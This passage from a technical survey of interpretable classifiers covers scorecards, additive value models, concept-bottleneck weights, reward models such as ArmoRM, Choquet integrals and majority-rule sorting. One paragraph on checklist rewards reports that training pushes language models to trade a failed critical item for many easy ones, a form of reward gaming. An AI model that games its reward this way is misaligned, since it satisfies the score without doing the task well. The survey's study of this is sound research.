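The cards are almost equally accurate, with AUROCs of 0.853 and 0.859 on new patients, but they can give the same patient different risks. A 65-year-old with an oval, sharply outlined lesion gets −4 points on card 1, a risk of 13.8 percent, and −1 point on card 2, a risk of 21.9 percent. Liu and colleagues regard the choice of cards as an advantage, since doctors can pick the one that fits their knowledge. However, the points on a card describe only one of several good rules. Someone who reads card 1 might conclude that an oval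 shape matters in itself, but card 2 is about as accurate without using that feature.

### A curve for each criterion

The two age rows on card 2 form a staircase: 0 points below 45, 1 point from 45, and 4 points from 60. An additive value model generalizes this by giving every criterion its own curve. Decision analysts have used such models for decades to sort alternatives into ordered classes, and the standard method is called UTADIS. The total value of an alternative a is

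U(a) = u₁(a) + … + uₙ(a),

where each uⱼ is a curve made of straight segments that never falls as the score on criterion j rises. The lowest possible total is 0 and the highest is 1. Cut-offs on the total separate the classes. Zhou, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *On the choice of loss function in preference disaggregation*, list uses that include grading credit risk, classifying suppliers and deciding how closely to monitor heart patients.

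Curves solve the radiologist's problem with film B. Suppose narrowing and spurs each add points along the same curve, which rises from 0 to 0.3 over the first half of the scale and from 0.3 to 0.4 over the second half, while calcification adds 0.2 times its score. Film A and its mirror image then total 0.54, film B 0.70 and film C 0.84 (0.40 for narrowing, 0.24 for spurs and 0.20 for calcification). A cut-off at 0.6 therefore classifies B and C as severe. If the curve instead reaches only 0.1 at the halfway point, film A totals 0.46 and film B 0.30, so a single strong sign counts for more. An additive model still can't make the importance of spurs depend on the amount of narrowing. That requires terms for interactions between pairs of criteria.

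The analyst starts from examples that the decision maker has already sorted and searches for curves and cut-offs that put each total in the right interval. UTADIS measures how far each total falls outside its interval and minimizes the sum of these errors. Zhou and colleagues compared this with minimizing the sum of the squared errors, which gives large misses more influence. With 20 examples from a university ranking (five criteria and four classes), squaring raised accuracy by 2.4 points on average. But when 10 percent of the examples were wrong by two or more classes, squaring lowered accuracy by up to 9.2 points.

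The curves, like the scorecards, are not unique. *Selection of a representative sorting model in a preference disaggregation setting* (2022) explains that if any additive model reproduces the decision maker's examples, infinitely many do, so the analyst needs another principle to choose among them. The decision maker may therefore see a bend in the chosen curve that her examples allow but do not require.

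Machine-learning researchers call their version a generalized additive model. It also sums one curve per feature, but the curves may rise and fall, and a function such as the logistic converts the total into a probability. In a neural additive model, a small network computes each curve. Plotting the curves shows the entire rule, but *BAM* (2026) points out that free-form curves can still be hard to interpret, so it restricts them to simple formulas.

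### What a weight tells the reader

In a two-class logistic model, raising concept j's score by 1 while the other scores stay the same multiplies the odds of the class by exp(wⱼ), where wⱼ is the concept's weight. A weight of 0.7 about doubles the odds. But readers can easily go wrong if they treat the weight as a measure of the concept's importance.

One reason is that concepts often occur together. Suppose two attributes have identical scores in every training image, and their weights need to add up to 4. The pairs (4, 0), (2, 2) and (7, −3) all give the same predictions on those images. An L1 penalty rules out the third pair but treats the other two equally, since the absolute values in each add up to 4. The elastic net also penalizes squared weights, which favors (2, 2). A weight of zero may therefore mean only that another concept's weight accounts for both, and a negative weight may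 offset an overly large weight on another concept. If the two attributes have different scores in new images, the predictions of the three models will differ too.

With more than two classes, a weight also can't be interpreted on its own. Adding the same amount to every class's weight for a concept leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between classes matter. Suppose spurs have weights of 0, 1 and 3 for the grades "none," "mild" and "severe." The weight for "mild" is positive, but in a knee that is already close to severe, a higher spur score makes "mild" less likely. *ParamBoost* (2026) gives the same warning about additive models, in which a class's probability can fall even when its curve only rises.

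Negative weights also cause confusion. On the scorecards, a sharp outline counts −5 and its absence counts 0. Giving 5 points for a blurred outline and starting every patient at −5 would produce the same risks, but it would change the list of reasons, because the missing sharp outline would now appear as evidence for cancer. Many CBMs also shift each score so that its average is zero. An absent concept then has a negative score, and a negative weight turns it into a positive contribution. The explanation for a black bird may list "red bill" as a reason, meaning that the bill isn't red. Knab and colleagues add that a score of zero can stand for weak evidence, clear evidence of absence, or missing information, and the sum treats all of these alike.

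In *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) argue that people recognize things by which features are present or absent, not by computing contributions. They give each class a list of 0s and 1s that states which concepts it should have, add up the gaps between each list and the scores, and choose the class with the smallest total distance. In their example, the list is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0), the scores are (0.7, 0.9, 0.1, 1, 0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2), and the distance is 1.4. The negative of this distance is still a weighted sum of the scores, in which every expected concept has a weight of +1, every unexpected one has −1, and the constant is minus the number of expected concepts. Restricting the weights to these two values makes the sum easier to read.

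Weights are also comparable only if the scores vary by similar amounts. If CLIP's similarity to "striped" varies by 0.20 between images and its similarity to "olive-green" varies by 0.05, then with equal weights "striped" affects the sum four times as much. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in reward models, which score a language model's answers so that training can reinforce the good ones. A second language model judges each answer on a list of criteria, and the reward is the average of its scores. The paper defines the gain Δₖ of criterion k as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of answers that don't. The criterion's real influence is then its weight wₖ multiplied by Δₖ, rather than wₖ alone.

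A model with nominally equal weights can have very unequal ones in practice, but rescaling the scores to make all gains equal can make the model worse. When Fan and colleagues rescaled scores this way, using the correct labels, the share of answer groups that the reward ranked perfectly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 percent on another. This is partly because stretching the scores of a criterion with a small gain also stretches their errors. Limiting how far any one criterion can separate two answers worked better.

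### Weights that change with the input

All the rules so far have fixed weights. Some newer models compute separate weights for each input, which makes them more accurate and changes what a reader can know about them.

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, present a model that discovers its concepts without labels. Each concept has an on-or-off score ĉⱼ and a vector vⱼ computed from the image. The total for class i is

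sᵢ = Σⱼ φᵢ(vⱼ) ĉⱼ,

where φᵢ is a small neural network that turns the vector into a weight. The model came within one or two points of an ordinary network's accuracy, even when it had only 30 concepts for 200 classes. De Santis and colleagues hold that it remains interpretable because each prediction is a linear combination of concept scores.

Each prediction, taken separately, is linear in the concept scores, but this guarantees very little. If a model of this form has a single concept that is always on, its total for class i is φᵢ(v₁), which can be almost any function of the image. The model is then a black box, even though its prediction is still linear in the concept scores. With 30 concepts, the scores do restrict the model, but the formula doesn't show how much the prediction depends on the scores and how much on the weights.

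Suppose two knee films both have film A's scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. A fixed rule must put them in the same class. A model with changing weights might use 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the first film, which gives 0.66, and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the second, which gives 0.34. With a threshold of 0.6, the model classes only the first film as severe. The radiologist can check either sum afterwards and find it correct, but she could not have predicted the decision from the scores alone. A locally linear rule therefore explains a decision only after it is made, unless she also knows how the weights arise.

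How much a reader can know in advance depends on what determines the weights. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model that scores an answer on 19 named attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Another network, the gate, assigns these attributes weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Wang and colleagues considered fixed weights too rigid, since safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when it asks for help with mathematics. The gate uses only the prompt, so all answers to one prompt get the same 19 weights, and a reader could write them down before seeing any answer.

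Most of ArmoRM's attribute scores rose with the length of the answer, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each, chosen to remove the correlation. A weight on helpfulness therefore also includes a penalty for verbosity. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, compared with 83.6 for a conventional reward model built on the same language model. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the gate, because the attribute scores and training data differed too. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses the plain average of the 19 attributes as an approximation for overall analyses of ArmoRM. It doesn't reduce the gate to one fixed direction, which would be misleading because the gate's weights change with the prompt.

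*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, using a few fixed linear rules instead of new weights for every input. In one of its tests, one rule scored 54.6, two scored 68.4 and five scored 69.1. Most of the gain came from adding the second rule, and a reader can study two rules in advance.

Since ArmoRM, much of the work on reward models has returned to weights that are written out. Developers write a checklist for each task, a language model judges every item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the judgments, with negative weights for things to avoid. Such a rule is easy to read, but it still allows compensation. Suppose one critical item has a weight of 5 and five easy items have a weight of 2 each. An answer that fails the critical item and passes all the others gets 10/15, while one that passes the critical item and two easy ones gets 9/15. According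 to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training pushes language models toward this kind of trade-off. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prevents it by setting the reward to zero whenever an answer fails an essential item.

### Short explanations and correct ones

A short list of nonzero weights is useful only if the concepts on it are really in the picture. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, require three things of an interpretable concept model. Few concepts should be active for each image, the active ones should be correct, and the predicted class should be right. They measure sparsity S as the share of concepts that are inactive, precision P as the share of active concepts that human annotators also marked, and accuracy A in the usual way. Clarity is the harmonic mean of the three:

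Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A).

Clarity is a harmonic mean, so it stays low if any one of its parts is low. The most accurate model in the main comparison on CUB classified 83 percent of the birds correctly and left 84 percent of the concepts inactive, but only 15 percent of its active concepts were correct. The ordinary average of these three figures is 0.61, while the model's Clarity is about 0.33.

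To vary the sparsity, Panousis and Marcos took a standard CBM with CUB's 312 attributes, ignored scores below a threshold, and retrained the linear layer for each threshold. In the table, the numbers of active concepts are calculated from their sparsity figures, and the last column is calculated with the formula above.

| Threshold | Active concepts per bird | Precision (%) | Accuracy (%) | Clarity |
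|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 298 | 11 | 81 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 75 | 35 | 79 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 36 | 52 | 72 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 65 | 62 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 88 | 15 | 0.35 |

Going from 298 concepts to 75 triples the precision and barely lowers accuracy. Further reductions lose more accuracy for each gain in precision. With three concepts per bird, the explanation is nearly always correct, but the classifier rarely identifies the species correctly.

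Panousis and Marcos's own best model, which learns which concepts to switch on for each image, is more accurate, reaching 77 percent with 54 percent precision and about 11 active concepts. They report a Clarity of 0.72 for it and 0.63 for the standard CBM. However, the 0.63 matches the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy alone, and when sparsity is included the two models score almost the same. Their model also computes its switches from CLIP's image vector, so its weights change with the input, and a reader can't work out the class from the concept scores alone.

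Penalties on the weights improved precision much less than thresholds on the scores. Panousis and Marcos rebuilt the post-hoc model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues with CUB's attribute names as its concepts, and counted a concept as active if its weighted contribution was large enough. Changing the elastic net's settings changed sparsity and accuracy considerably, but precision stayed at 10 to 11 percent, about what a random choice of attributes would give. The label-free model reached 17 percent at its best Clarity. Panousis and Marcos acknowledge that both methods were designed for much longer lists of phrases. CUB's labels for single images are also noisy, so some concepts counted as wrong may be right. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a result this close to chance. The elastic net keeps concepts that help separate the classes, and its formula does not favor those that are visible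 in the image.

Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people the active concepts for a series of birds and asked whether the model had classified each bird correctly. Across eight models, participants' average confidence in the model correlated at 0.97 with Clarity, 0.94 with precision alone and −0.47 with accuracy. Eight models are too few to establish that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does. The negative correlation with accuracy is not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that people trusted the more accurate models more.

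## What does a Choquet integral add?

In a weighted sum, a concept's influence doesn't depend on the other concepts' scores. But a radiologist may consider bone spurs strong evidence only if the joint space has also narrowed. Or she may see the two signs as symptoms of the same damage, so that either one is enough and the other adds nothing. A weighted sum can't express either rule, even if each score is first transformed by its own curve.

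*On the Identifiability of Hierarchical Decision Models* (Bresson, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a house buyer who would use public transportation only to get downtown. For her, a house near a station, a house near downtown and a house near both are equally good, and all three are better than a house near neither. An additive model can't represent these preferences, because it adds the same amount to every house's score for a nearby station. That amount would have to be zero for the house near both to tie with the house near downtown, but positive for the house near the station to beat the house near neither.

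A classifier that adds up weighted signs can imitate the simplest cases with a cut-off. If two yes-or-no signs each have a weight of one half, a cut-off of 0.75 requires both, while a cut-off of 0.25 is met by either. But no weights and cut-off can produce the rule "narrowing and spurs, or calcification and swelling." Each of these pairs would have to reach the cut-off, so the four weights would add up to at least twice the cut-off. Narrowing with calcification, and spurs with swelling, would have to stay below it, so the same weights would also add up to less than twice the cut-off, which is impossible.

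### A weight for every group

A Choquet integral replaces the list of weights with a capacity, written μ, which gives every group of criteria a weight between 0 and 1. The empty group has weight 0, the full group has weight 1, and adding a criterion to a group never lowers its weight. In Sebag's house example, a garage and a nearby road show synergy because their weight together is more than the sum of their separate weights. Closeness to downtown and closeness to public transportation show redundancy because their weight together is less than that sum. If every group's weight equals the sum of its members' weights, the Choquet integral is an ordinary weighted sum.

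To calculate the integral, sort the scores from lowest to highest, u₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ u₍ₙ₎, and set u₍₀₎ = 0. Then

C(u) = Σᵢ (u₍ᵢ₎ − u₍ᵢ₋₁₎) · μ({(i), …, (n)}).

One can picture a bar rising from 0 to 1. At each height, some criteria have scores that reach the bar, and the integral adds up the weight of that group over all heights. (The related Sugeno integral uses minima and maxima in place of the products and sums.)

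Suppose that in the knee example each sign alone has a weight of 0.2, narrowing and spurs together have 0.8, calcification paired with either one has 0.4, and all three together have 1. Film A scores 0.9 for narrowing, 0.1 for spurs and 0.5 for calcification. All three signs count from 0 to 0.1, narrowing and calcification count from 0.1 to 0.5, and only narrowing counts from 0.5 to 0.9. The Choquet integral multiplies the length of each range by the weight of the signs that count in it and adds the results, which gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.34.

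### Keeping only the pairs

The weights of the empty group and the full group are fixed, so a capacity on n criteria has 2ⁿ − 2 free values. That is 6 for the three knee signs and about 5 × 10³³ for CUB's 112 attributes. To reduce the number, analysts rewrite the integral as

C(u) = Σ_S m(S) · min_{j∈S} uⱼ,

with one coefficient m(S) for each nonempty group S. A 2-additive Choquet integral sets the coefficients of all groups larger than two to zero. What remains is one coefficient for each criterion and one for each pair, or n(n + 1)/2 in total, which for 112 attributes is 6,328.

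A pair's coefficient is negative when the two criteria are redundant, and negative coefficients make it harder to ensure that a higher score never lowers the total. Since max(x, y) = x + y − min(x, y), a negative coefficient on a minimum can be turned into a positive one on a maximum. The integral then has the form

C(u) = Σⱼ aⱼuⱼ + Σ_{j<l} [ bⱼₗ min(uⱼ, uₗ) + cⱼₗ max(uⱼ, uₗ) ],

in which all n² weights are zero or positive and add up to 1. Raising a score never lowers that score, a minimum or a maximum, so with no negative weights the total can't fall either. And because every term lies between 0 and 1, so does the total.

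For the films, narrowing and spurs each have a weight of 0.2, and the remaining 0.4 goes to either the minimum or the maximum of their scores, depending on the kind of pair weight.

| Film | Equal weights of 1/3 | 0.4 on the minimum | 0.4 on the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

With the minimum, film B ranks above both film A and a film with A's narrowing and spur scores swapped, which also gets 0.34. No weighted sum could produce this ranking. With the maximum, one strong sign is nearly enough, and film A counts as severe at a cut-off of 0.6. A Choquet integral of equal scores always returns that score, so film B gets 0.5 in every column.

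The effect of the spur score now depends on the narrowing score. With the weight on the minimum, raising film A's spur score by 0.1 adds 0.06 to the total, because spurs have the lower score. In the film with the scores swapped, the same increase adds only 0.02, because narrowing is the minimum.

A 2-additive integral can't require all three signs at once, because it is restricted to interactions between pairs. Its weight for the group of three is the sum of the pairs' weights minus the sum of the single signs' weights, so if every pair has zero weight, the whole group does too.

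### How much each concept counts

A reader may still want one number for the importance of each concept. The usual choice is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games and is a concept's average contribution over all the groups of other concepts it could join. For a 2-additive Choquet integral, it is

Shapley(j) = aⱼ + ½ Σ_{l≠j} (bⱼₗ + cⱼₗ).

The half comes from averaging over every order in which the three signs can be added one at a time. The weight on a minimum counts only once both signs are present, so it goes to the one added later, which is spurs in half of the orders. The weight on a maximum goes to the one added earlier, which is also spurs in half of the orders. Spurs therefore have a Shapley value of 0.2 + 0.4/2 = 0.4, narrowing also has 0.4, and calcification has 0.2. The three values add up to 1.

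These values are the same whether the pair weight is on the minimum or the maximum, although film A gets 0.34 in one case and 0.66 in the other. The radiologist therefore can't tell from Shapley values alone whether both signs are necessary or one is enough. Labreuche (2024), in *Towards the Use of Decision Models (Hierarchy of Choquet Integrals)*, adds an interaction value for each pair, which is positive for a weight on the minimum (here +0.4) and negative for a weight on the maximum (here −0.4).

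### Trees of Choquet integrals

With a dozen criteria, even the pairs are hard to survey, so analysts arrange the criteria in a tree and combine a few at a time. *Neural Representation and Learning of Hierarchical 2-additive Choquet Integrals* (Bresson, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a company buying a car. The company first combines purchase price and maintenance cost into an overall price, and doors, seats and trunk into comfort. It then combines comfort and safety into a technical score, and finally combines that score with the overall price. With general capacities, this tree has 12 parameters, whereas a single integral over all six criteria has 62. A tree of 2-additive integrals can also express requirements that a single 2-additive integral can't. For example, it can require three signs at once by taking the minimum of two of them, then the minimum of that result and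 the third.

Shapley values don't work well in a tree, because a node's importance may differ from the sum of its children's. Atienza and colleagues instead use the Winter value, which multiplies the Shapley values along the path from a criterion to the top. Suppose narrowing and spurs form a "joint damage" node in which each has a Shapley value of 0.5, and joint damage has a Shapley value of 0.8 in the top node. The Winter value of spurs is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

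Analysts used to design such trees by hand in long sessions with experts. Bresson and colleagues still ask an expert for the tree, but they learn everything else from examples. Each node becomes a small network that computes a weighted sum of its children's scores and their minima and maxima. The learned weights come from a function that returns only positive numbers and are then rescaled, so each node computes a valid Choquet integral throughout training. Other small networks learn a rising curve for each attribute. Every part is differentiable almost everywhere, so backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, can adjust the curves and weights together.

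They tested the method on small datasets and averaged the error over 1,000 random splits into training and test examples. In the table, the weighted sum is a logistic regression, and the last column is a network with one hidden layer and no constraints.

| Error (%) | Weighted sum | One Choquet integral | One integral with learned curves | Tree with learned curves | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
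| Car evaluation | 11.0 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Journal ratings | 25.0 | 20.7 | 19.7 | 21.6 | 18.0 |
| Mammography | 19.6 | 19.5 | 16.6 | 19.1 | 17.9 |
| Fuel economy | 9.0 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 11.3 |

On the car evaluations, pair weights alone nearly halve the error of the weighted sum, and the tree reduces it much further. The learned model gives most importance to safety and passenger capacity, with strong synergy between them. On mammography, pair weights alone change almost nothing, and the gain comes from the curves. Trees helped where an expert had supplied them. For the other three datasets in the table, the researchers had to guess the trees, which did slightly worse than a single integral. They conclude that using no tree is better than using an irrelevant one.

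### When there is only one reading

Two people who train the same kind of model on the same data would like to get the same explanation. A class of models is identifiable if any two models in it that give the same output for every input have the same parameters. Labreuche illustrates this with straight lines. The formula ax + b is identifiable, but abx is not, because a = 3 and b = 4 give the same line as a = 6 and b = 2.

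Bresson and colleagues proved in 2021 that trees of Choquet integrals are identifiable under mild conditions. If the tree is known, the curves and capacities are unique as long as every criterion affects the result and each attribute's curve is continuous and ranges from 0 to 1. The tree is also unique if, in addition, the curves are piecewise smooth and the tree contains neither of two kinds of node. The first is a node whose children split into groups that don't interact. For example, the average of four scores is also the average of two pairs' averages, so nobody could tell from the final score whether the tree has one level or two. The second is a node that only takes a minimum, because minima can also be regrouped without changing the result.

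Their proof recovers the tree from the points where the model's slope changes. A Choquet integral is linear while the order of the scores stays the same, and its slope changes where two scores tie. In a tree, some of these ties are between a single score and a combination of others. If the slope changes where (u₁ + u₂)/2 = u₃, criteria 1 and 2 belong to one branch and criterion 3 to another. The proof fails for networks in which a criterion can feed several nodes, and such networks are generally not identifiable.

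The theorem assumes that we know the output for every possible input, but a dataset may give us much less information. In all three knee films, narrowing scores at least as high as spurs, so the minimum of the two is always the spur score. The Choquet integral with 0.4 on that minimum gives these films the same totals as a plain weighted sum with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Yet the Choquet integral implies that spurs matter mainly in combination with narrowing, while the weighted sum implies that they matter three times as much as narrowing. We can tell the two apart only with a film that scores higher for spurs than for narrowing. The film with A's scores swapped, for instance, gets 0.34 from the Choquet integral and 0.66 from the weighted sum.

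The theorem also applies to the capacity, not to the weights in the min-and-max form. Putting weights of 0.1 on both the minimum and the maximum of a pair has the same effect as adding 0.1 to the weight of each criterion, because the minimum and maximum of two scores add up to their sum. The Shapley values are the same either way, but someone who looks only at the pair weights would see an interaction that isn't there. The difference between the two pair weights is a safer guide to the interaction.

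In practice, learning can still be very stable. In the 2020 experiments, Bresson and colleagues trained a model 100 times on data about computer processors and converted each result into the 21 coefficients m(S). No coefficient had a standard deviation above 0.011. On artificial data, the method recovered the model that had generated the labels. The 2021 paper leaves open how much the parameters of two models can differ when their outputs are close but not identical, which is the relevant question for models trained on noisy examples.

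### Explaining an image network

In Cut the Black Box, Atienza and colleagues train a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of the image network they want to explain, the "teacher". The student has one tree of Choquet integrals for each class, with CLIP scores as the leaves. The same training also fits two translators between the values of the student's nodes and the teacher's internal vector, to make it more likely that the two models agree for the same reasons.

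The results are easy to read. For the class "truck," four concepts (delivery branding, truck cab, trailer and heavy-duty tires) account for about 75 percent of the Winter values. "Deer" depends mostly on "grazing," so Atienza and colleagues doubt that the teacher would recognize a deer on a beach. In a model of clothing pictures, 86 percent of the weight for "T-shirt" is on the maximum of two nodes, so a high value on either node is enough.

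In decision analysis, an expert groups the criteria into meaningful nodes such as "comfort." Here the program draws a balanced tree at random. Two concepts can interact directly only if they fall under the same node, and a node can combine unrelated concepts such as "trailer" and "beak shape." Atienza and colleagues report that Winter values vary little between runs that use the same tree. They leave finding groupings that stay stable when the tree changes for later work.

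An explanation of the student explains the teacher only if the two behave alike. The researchers define faithfulness as the share of test images on which both choose the same class, but in their results tables they report accuracy against the correct labels. These figures still limit how faithful the student can be, because two models whose accuracy differs by 51 points must disagree on at least 51 percent of the images.

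| Images | Teacher | Teacher's accuracy (%) | Student's accuracy (%) | Least possible disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 89 | 91 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 95 | 85 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-18 | 93 | 56 | 37 |
| CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer | 78 | 27 | 51 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Vision transformer | 80 | 21 | 59 |

The method works well on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of everyday objects. The student model agrees with its teacher, ResNet-18, on at least 80 percent of the images, and it is more accurate than a decision tree on the same concepts, which reached 81 percent. With 100 or 200 classes, student and teacher disagree on most images. Atienza and colleagues attribute this to the concept list, which they consider too coarse to separate similar classes. They attribute poor results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small gray clothing pictures,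 to CLIP. The choice of concepts also had a large effect on CIFAR-10. When they replaced the concepts suggested by a language model with a more general vocabulary that included the most common English nouns and adjectives, accuracy fell from 91 to 37 percent, and "cute" became a leading reason for classifying an image as a cat.

They remark that low accuracy doesn't seem to make the explanations less relevant. The concepts may well suit the classes, but a student whose predictions differ from its teacher's on more than half of the images is weak evidence about how the teacher decides.

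### Choquet integrals as the classifier

*CHOQOLATE* uses Choquet integrals to classify the image directly, without a teacher. A first layer combines the CLIP scores into eight nodes, and a second layer combines the nodes into a total for each class. Every node receives every concept, so the first layer is not a tree, and the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply. For CUB, with 226 concepts and 200 species, the two layers have about 421,000 weights, compared with 45,200 for a linear layer from concepts to species.

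Most of these weights end up near zero, and the paper derives the reason for a single layer. Let φᵢ(u) be the value of term i (a score, a minimum or a maximum). A softmax function computes the weights wᵢ from unrestricted numbers θᵢ, so that they are positive and add up to 1. If ŷ is the predicted probability of a class and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the gradient of the loss is

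∂L/∂θᵢ = (ŷ − y) · wᵢ · (φᵢ(u) − C(u)).

For the correct class, ŷ − y is negative, so a training step raises θᵢ if the term's value exceeds the class's current total and lowers it otherwise. The step is proportional to wᵢ, so it is tiny for a term that already has little weight, and such a term rarely recovers. The weights sum to 1, so when one term gains weight, others lose it. On COCO, a set of everyday scenes that the model sorts by type of place, one node first put nearly all its weight on "train" and later added related concepts, while another started with "frisbee."

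The paper compares the method with four others, all limited to eight nodes.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | *CHOQOLATE* (%) | Best other method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, dogs and cars | 3 | 39 | 95.1 | 96.7 |
| Architectural styles | 4 | 15 | 68.9 | 58.1 |
| COCO places | 6 | 80 | 64.2 | 56.9 |
| CUB birds | 200 | 226 | 34.2 | 35.8 |

Eight numbers are too few to tell 200 species apart, and the model is far less accurate on CUB than the concept models without this limit. The exact figure is uncertain. A separate experiment in the paper, described as using the same standard settings, gives an accuracy of 54.6 percent for all 200 species and 88.5 percent for a subset of 20.

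The nodes are much more selective than those of the other methods. On a scale from 0 (a node uses all concepts equally) to 1 (it relies on just one), they average 0.98 on CUB, while the other methods score between 0.32 and 0.48. In the model for cats, dogs and cars, one node combines ears, muzzle and torso, and another combines bodywork, license plate and engine. But the minima and maxima contribute little to this selectivity. On COCO, a version with only single scores and softmax weights was about as accurate and nearly as selective as one that also had pair terms. Adding a penalty on the pair weights made the nodes somewhat more selective. Most of the benefit comes from positive weights that add up to 1, which a plain weighted average can also have.

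Positive weights also make it simple to remove a concept after training. The user sets every first-layer weight that involves the concept to zero, including its pair weights, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The paper tests this on two datasets with misleading clues. Waterbirds contains images of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the type of bird in 95 percent of the training images but only half of the test images. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and gender is the misleading clue. The researchers removed nine background concepts, such as "sea" and "trees," from the Waterbirds model and twelve concepts, such as "lipstick" and "beard," from the CelebA model. The table gives average accuracy and, after the slash, accuracy on the group of images where the model does worst, such as water birds on land.

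| Model | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All concepts | 84.6 / 46.5 | 89.2 / 23.9 |
| Misleading concepts removed after training | 89.5 / 68.3 | 92.4 / 37.8 |
| Trained without the misleading concepts | 88.4 / 60.3 | 91.8 / 32.2 |
| Group-DRO, a method that needs group labels in training | 82.1 / 67.3 | 85.5 / 47.2 |

Removing misleading concepts without retraining the model raises the worst group's accuracy by about 22 points on Waterbirds and 14 on CelebA. Results for that group vary by 10 to 12 points between runs, so the apparent advantage over training without the concepts may be chance. Removal also requires someone to know which concepts are misleading. The comparison doesn't include a linear model with the same concepts deleted, so it can't show whether removal works because of the Choquet form. On CelebA, the model still misclassifies over 60 percent of the worst group,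 which suggests that the remaining concepts carry much of the same bias.

### Do CLIP scores suit a model of preferences?

Choquet integrals come from the study of preferences, where it is natural to assume that a higher score is never worse and that all scores share a scale, so that 0.5 on one criterion is as good as 0.5 on another.

Decision analysts build their scores to meet these conditions. The house buyer wants a large road nearby, but not so close that she hears the traffic. Two kilometers is ideal, 100 meters is too close, and ten kilometers is too far. A curve that peaks at two kilometers converts distance into satisfaction, and more satisfaction is never worse. Sebag describes a version of the Choquet network that can learn both peaks and valleys and choose the right shape from the data.

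A shared scale matters because a minimum compares one score with another. In *An outranking Choquet integral formulation for multi-criteria sorting problems with heterogeneous scales*, Pelissari and Duarte demonstrate this with three cars. The first reaches 210 km/h and travels 10 kilometers per liter. The others reach 202 and 200 km/h and travel 12 kilometers per liter. Speed and fuel economy have equal Shapley values and some synergy. If the buyer grades each property from 1 to 3, the first car ties with the second for best. If she rescales each property to run from 0 for its lowest value to 1 for its highest, the first car ties with the third for worst. A weighted sum also depends on the scale, but an analyst who doubles one score can halve its weight to keep the same totals. No such correction works for a minimum, because doubling one score can change which of the two is smaller.

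CLIP similarities fit these assumptions poorly. *CHOQOLATE* rescales each concept's similarities so that the lowest in the training set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A score of 0.5 for "tail" then means that the image's similarity is halfway between those two extremes, not that a tail is half visible or has even odds of being there. Suppose the training similarities for "tail" range from 0.10 to 0.30, and an image has 0.20. Its score is 0.5, but adding one training image with a similarity of 0.50 would lower that score to 0.25. If the image scores 0.4 on "muzzle," the minimum of its two scores would switch from muzzle to tail.

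Cut the Black Box applies a softmax to the similarities, which forces the scores of all concepts to add up to 1. A closer match with "wheels" therefore lowers the score for "trailer." If the truck model gives "trailer" more weight than "wheels," its total can fall because the picture shows clearer wheels. Raising one concept score while the others stay the same still never lowers the total, but raising a similarity can. Adding a word to the concept list also changes every score.

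For bird species the rule is questionable, because a concept such as "curved beak" isn't a criterion. A Choquet integral for a species with a straight beak can ignore a high "curved beak" score but can't count it against the species. *CHOQOLATE* acknowledges that its explanations never mention absent concepts. The absence of ears can help the class "car" only by lowering the totals of "cat" and "dog," and the explanation for "car" won't show this.

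This mismatch may be one reason pair terms nearly halved the error on the car evaluations but made little difference on COCO, although the two tasks differ in many other ways. The radiologists' knee grades that Koh and colleagues used look more suitable, because each sign is a criterion for severity. An analyst would still have to establish that a middling grade for spurs is as serious as a middling grade for narrowing before taking a minimum.

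## When do thresholds, majorities and rules decide the class?

A classifier that compares each score only with that score's own threshold doesn't need to compare spurs with narrowing. The class then depends on which thresholds the scores pass, not on how far they pass them. Decision analysts have used such rules for sorting since the 1970s, and machine learning uses similar logic rules over concepts. Both kinds of rule limit or prevent compensation, so a very high score on one sign may do nothing to offset a low score on another.

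### Sorting by majority

In majority-rule sorting, or MR-Sort, each criterion j has a weight wⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. Each class has a threshold bⱼ for every criterion. As Minoungou, Mousseau and colleagues (2021), in *Learning MR-Sort Models from Non-Monotone Data*, define the rule, an input qualifies for the class if the criteria it passes have enough total weight:

Σ_{j: cⱼ ≥ bⱼ} wⱼ ≥ λ,

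where λ is the required majority. If there are several ordered classes, the thresholds rise from class to class, and the input goes to the highest class for which it qualifies.

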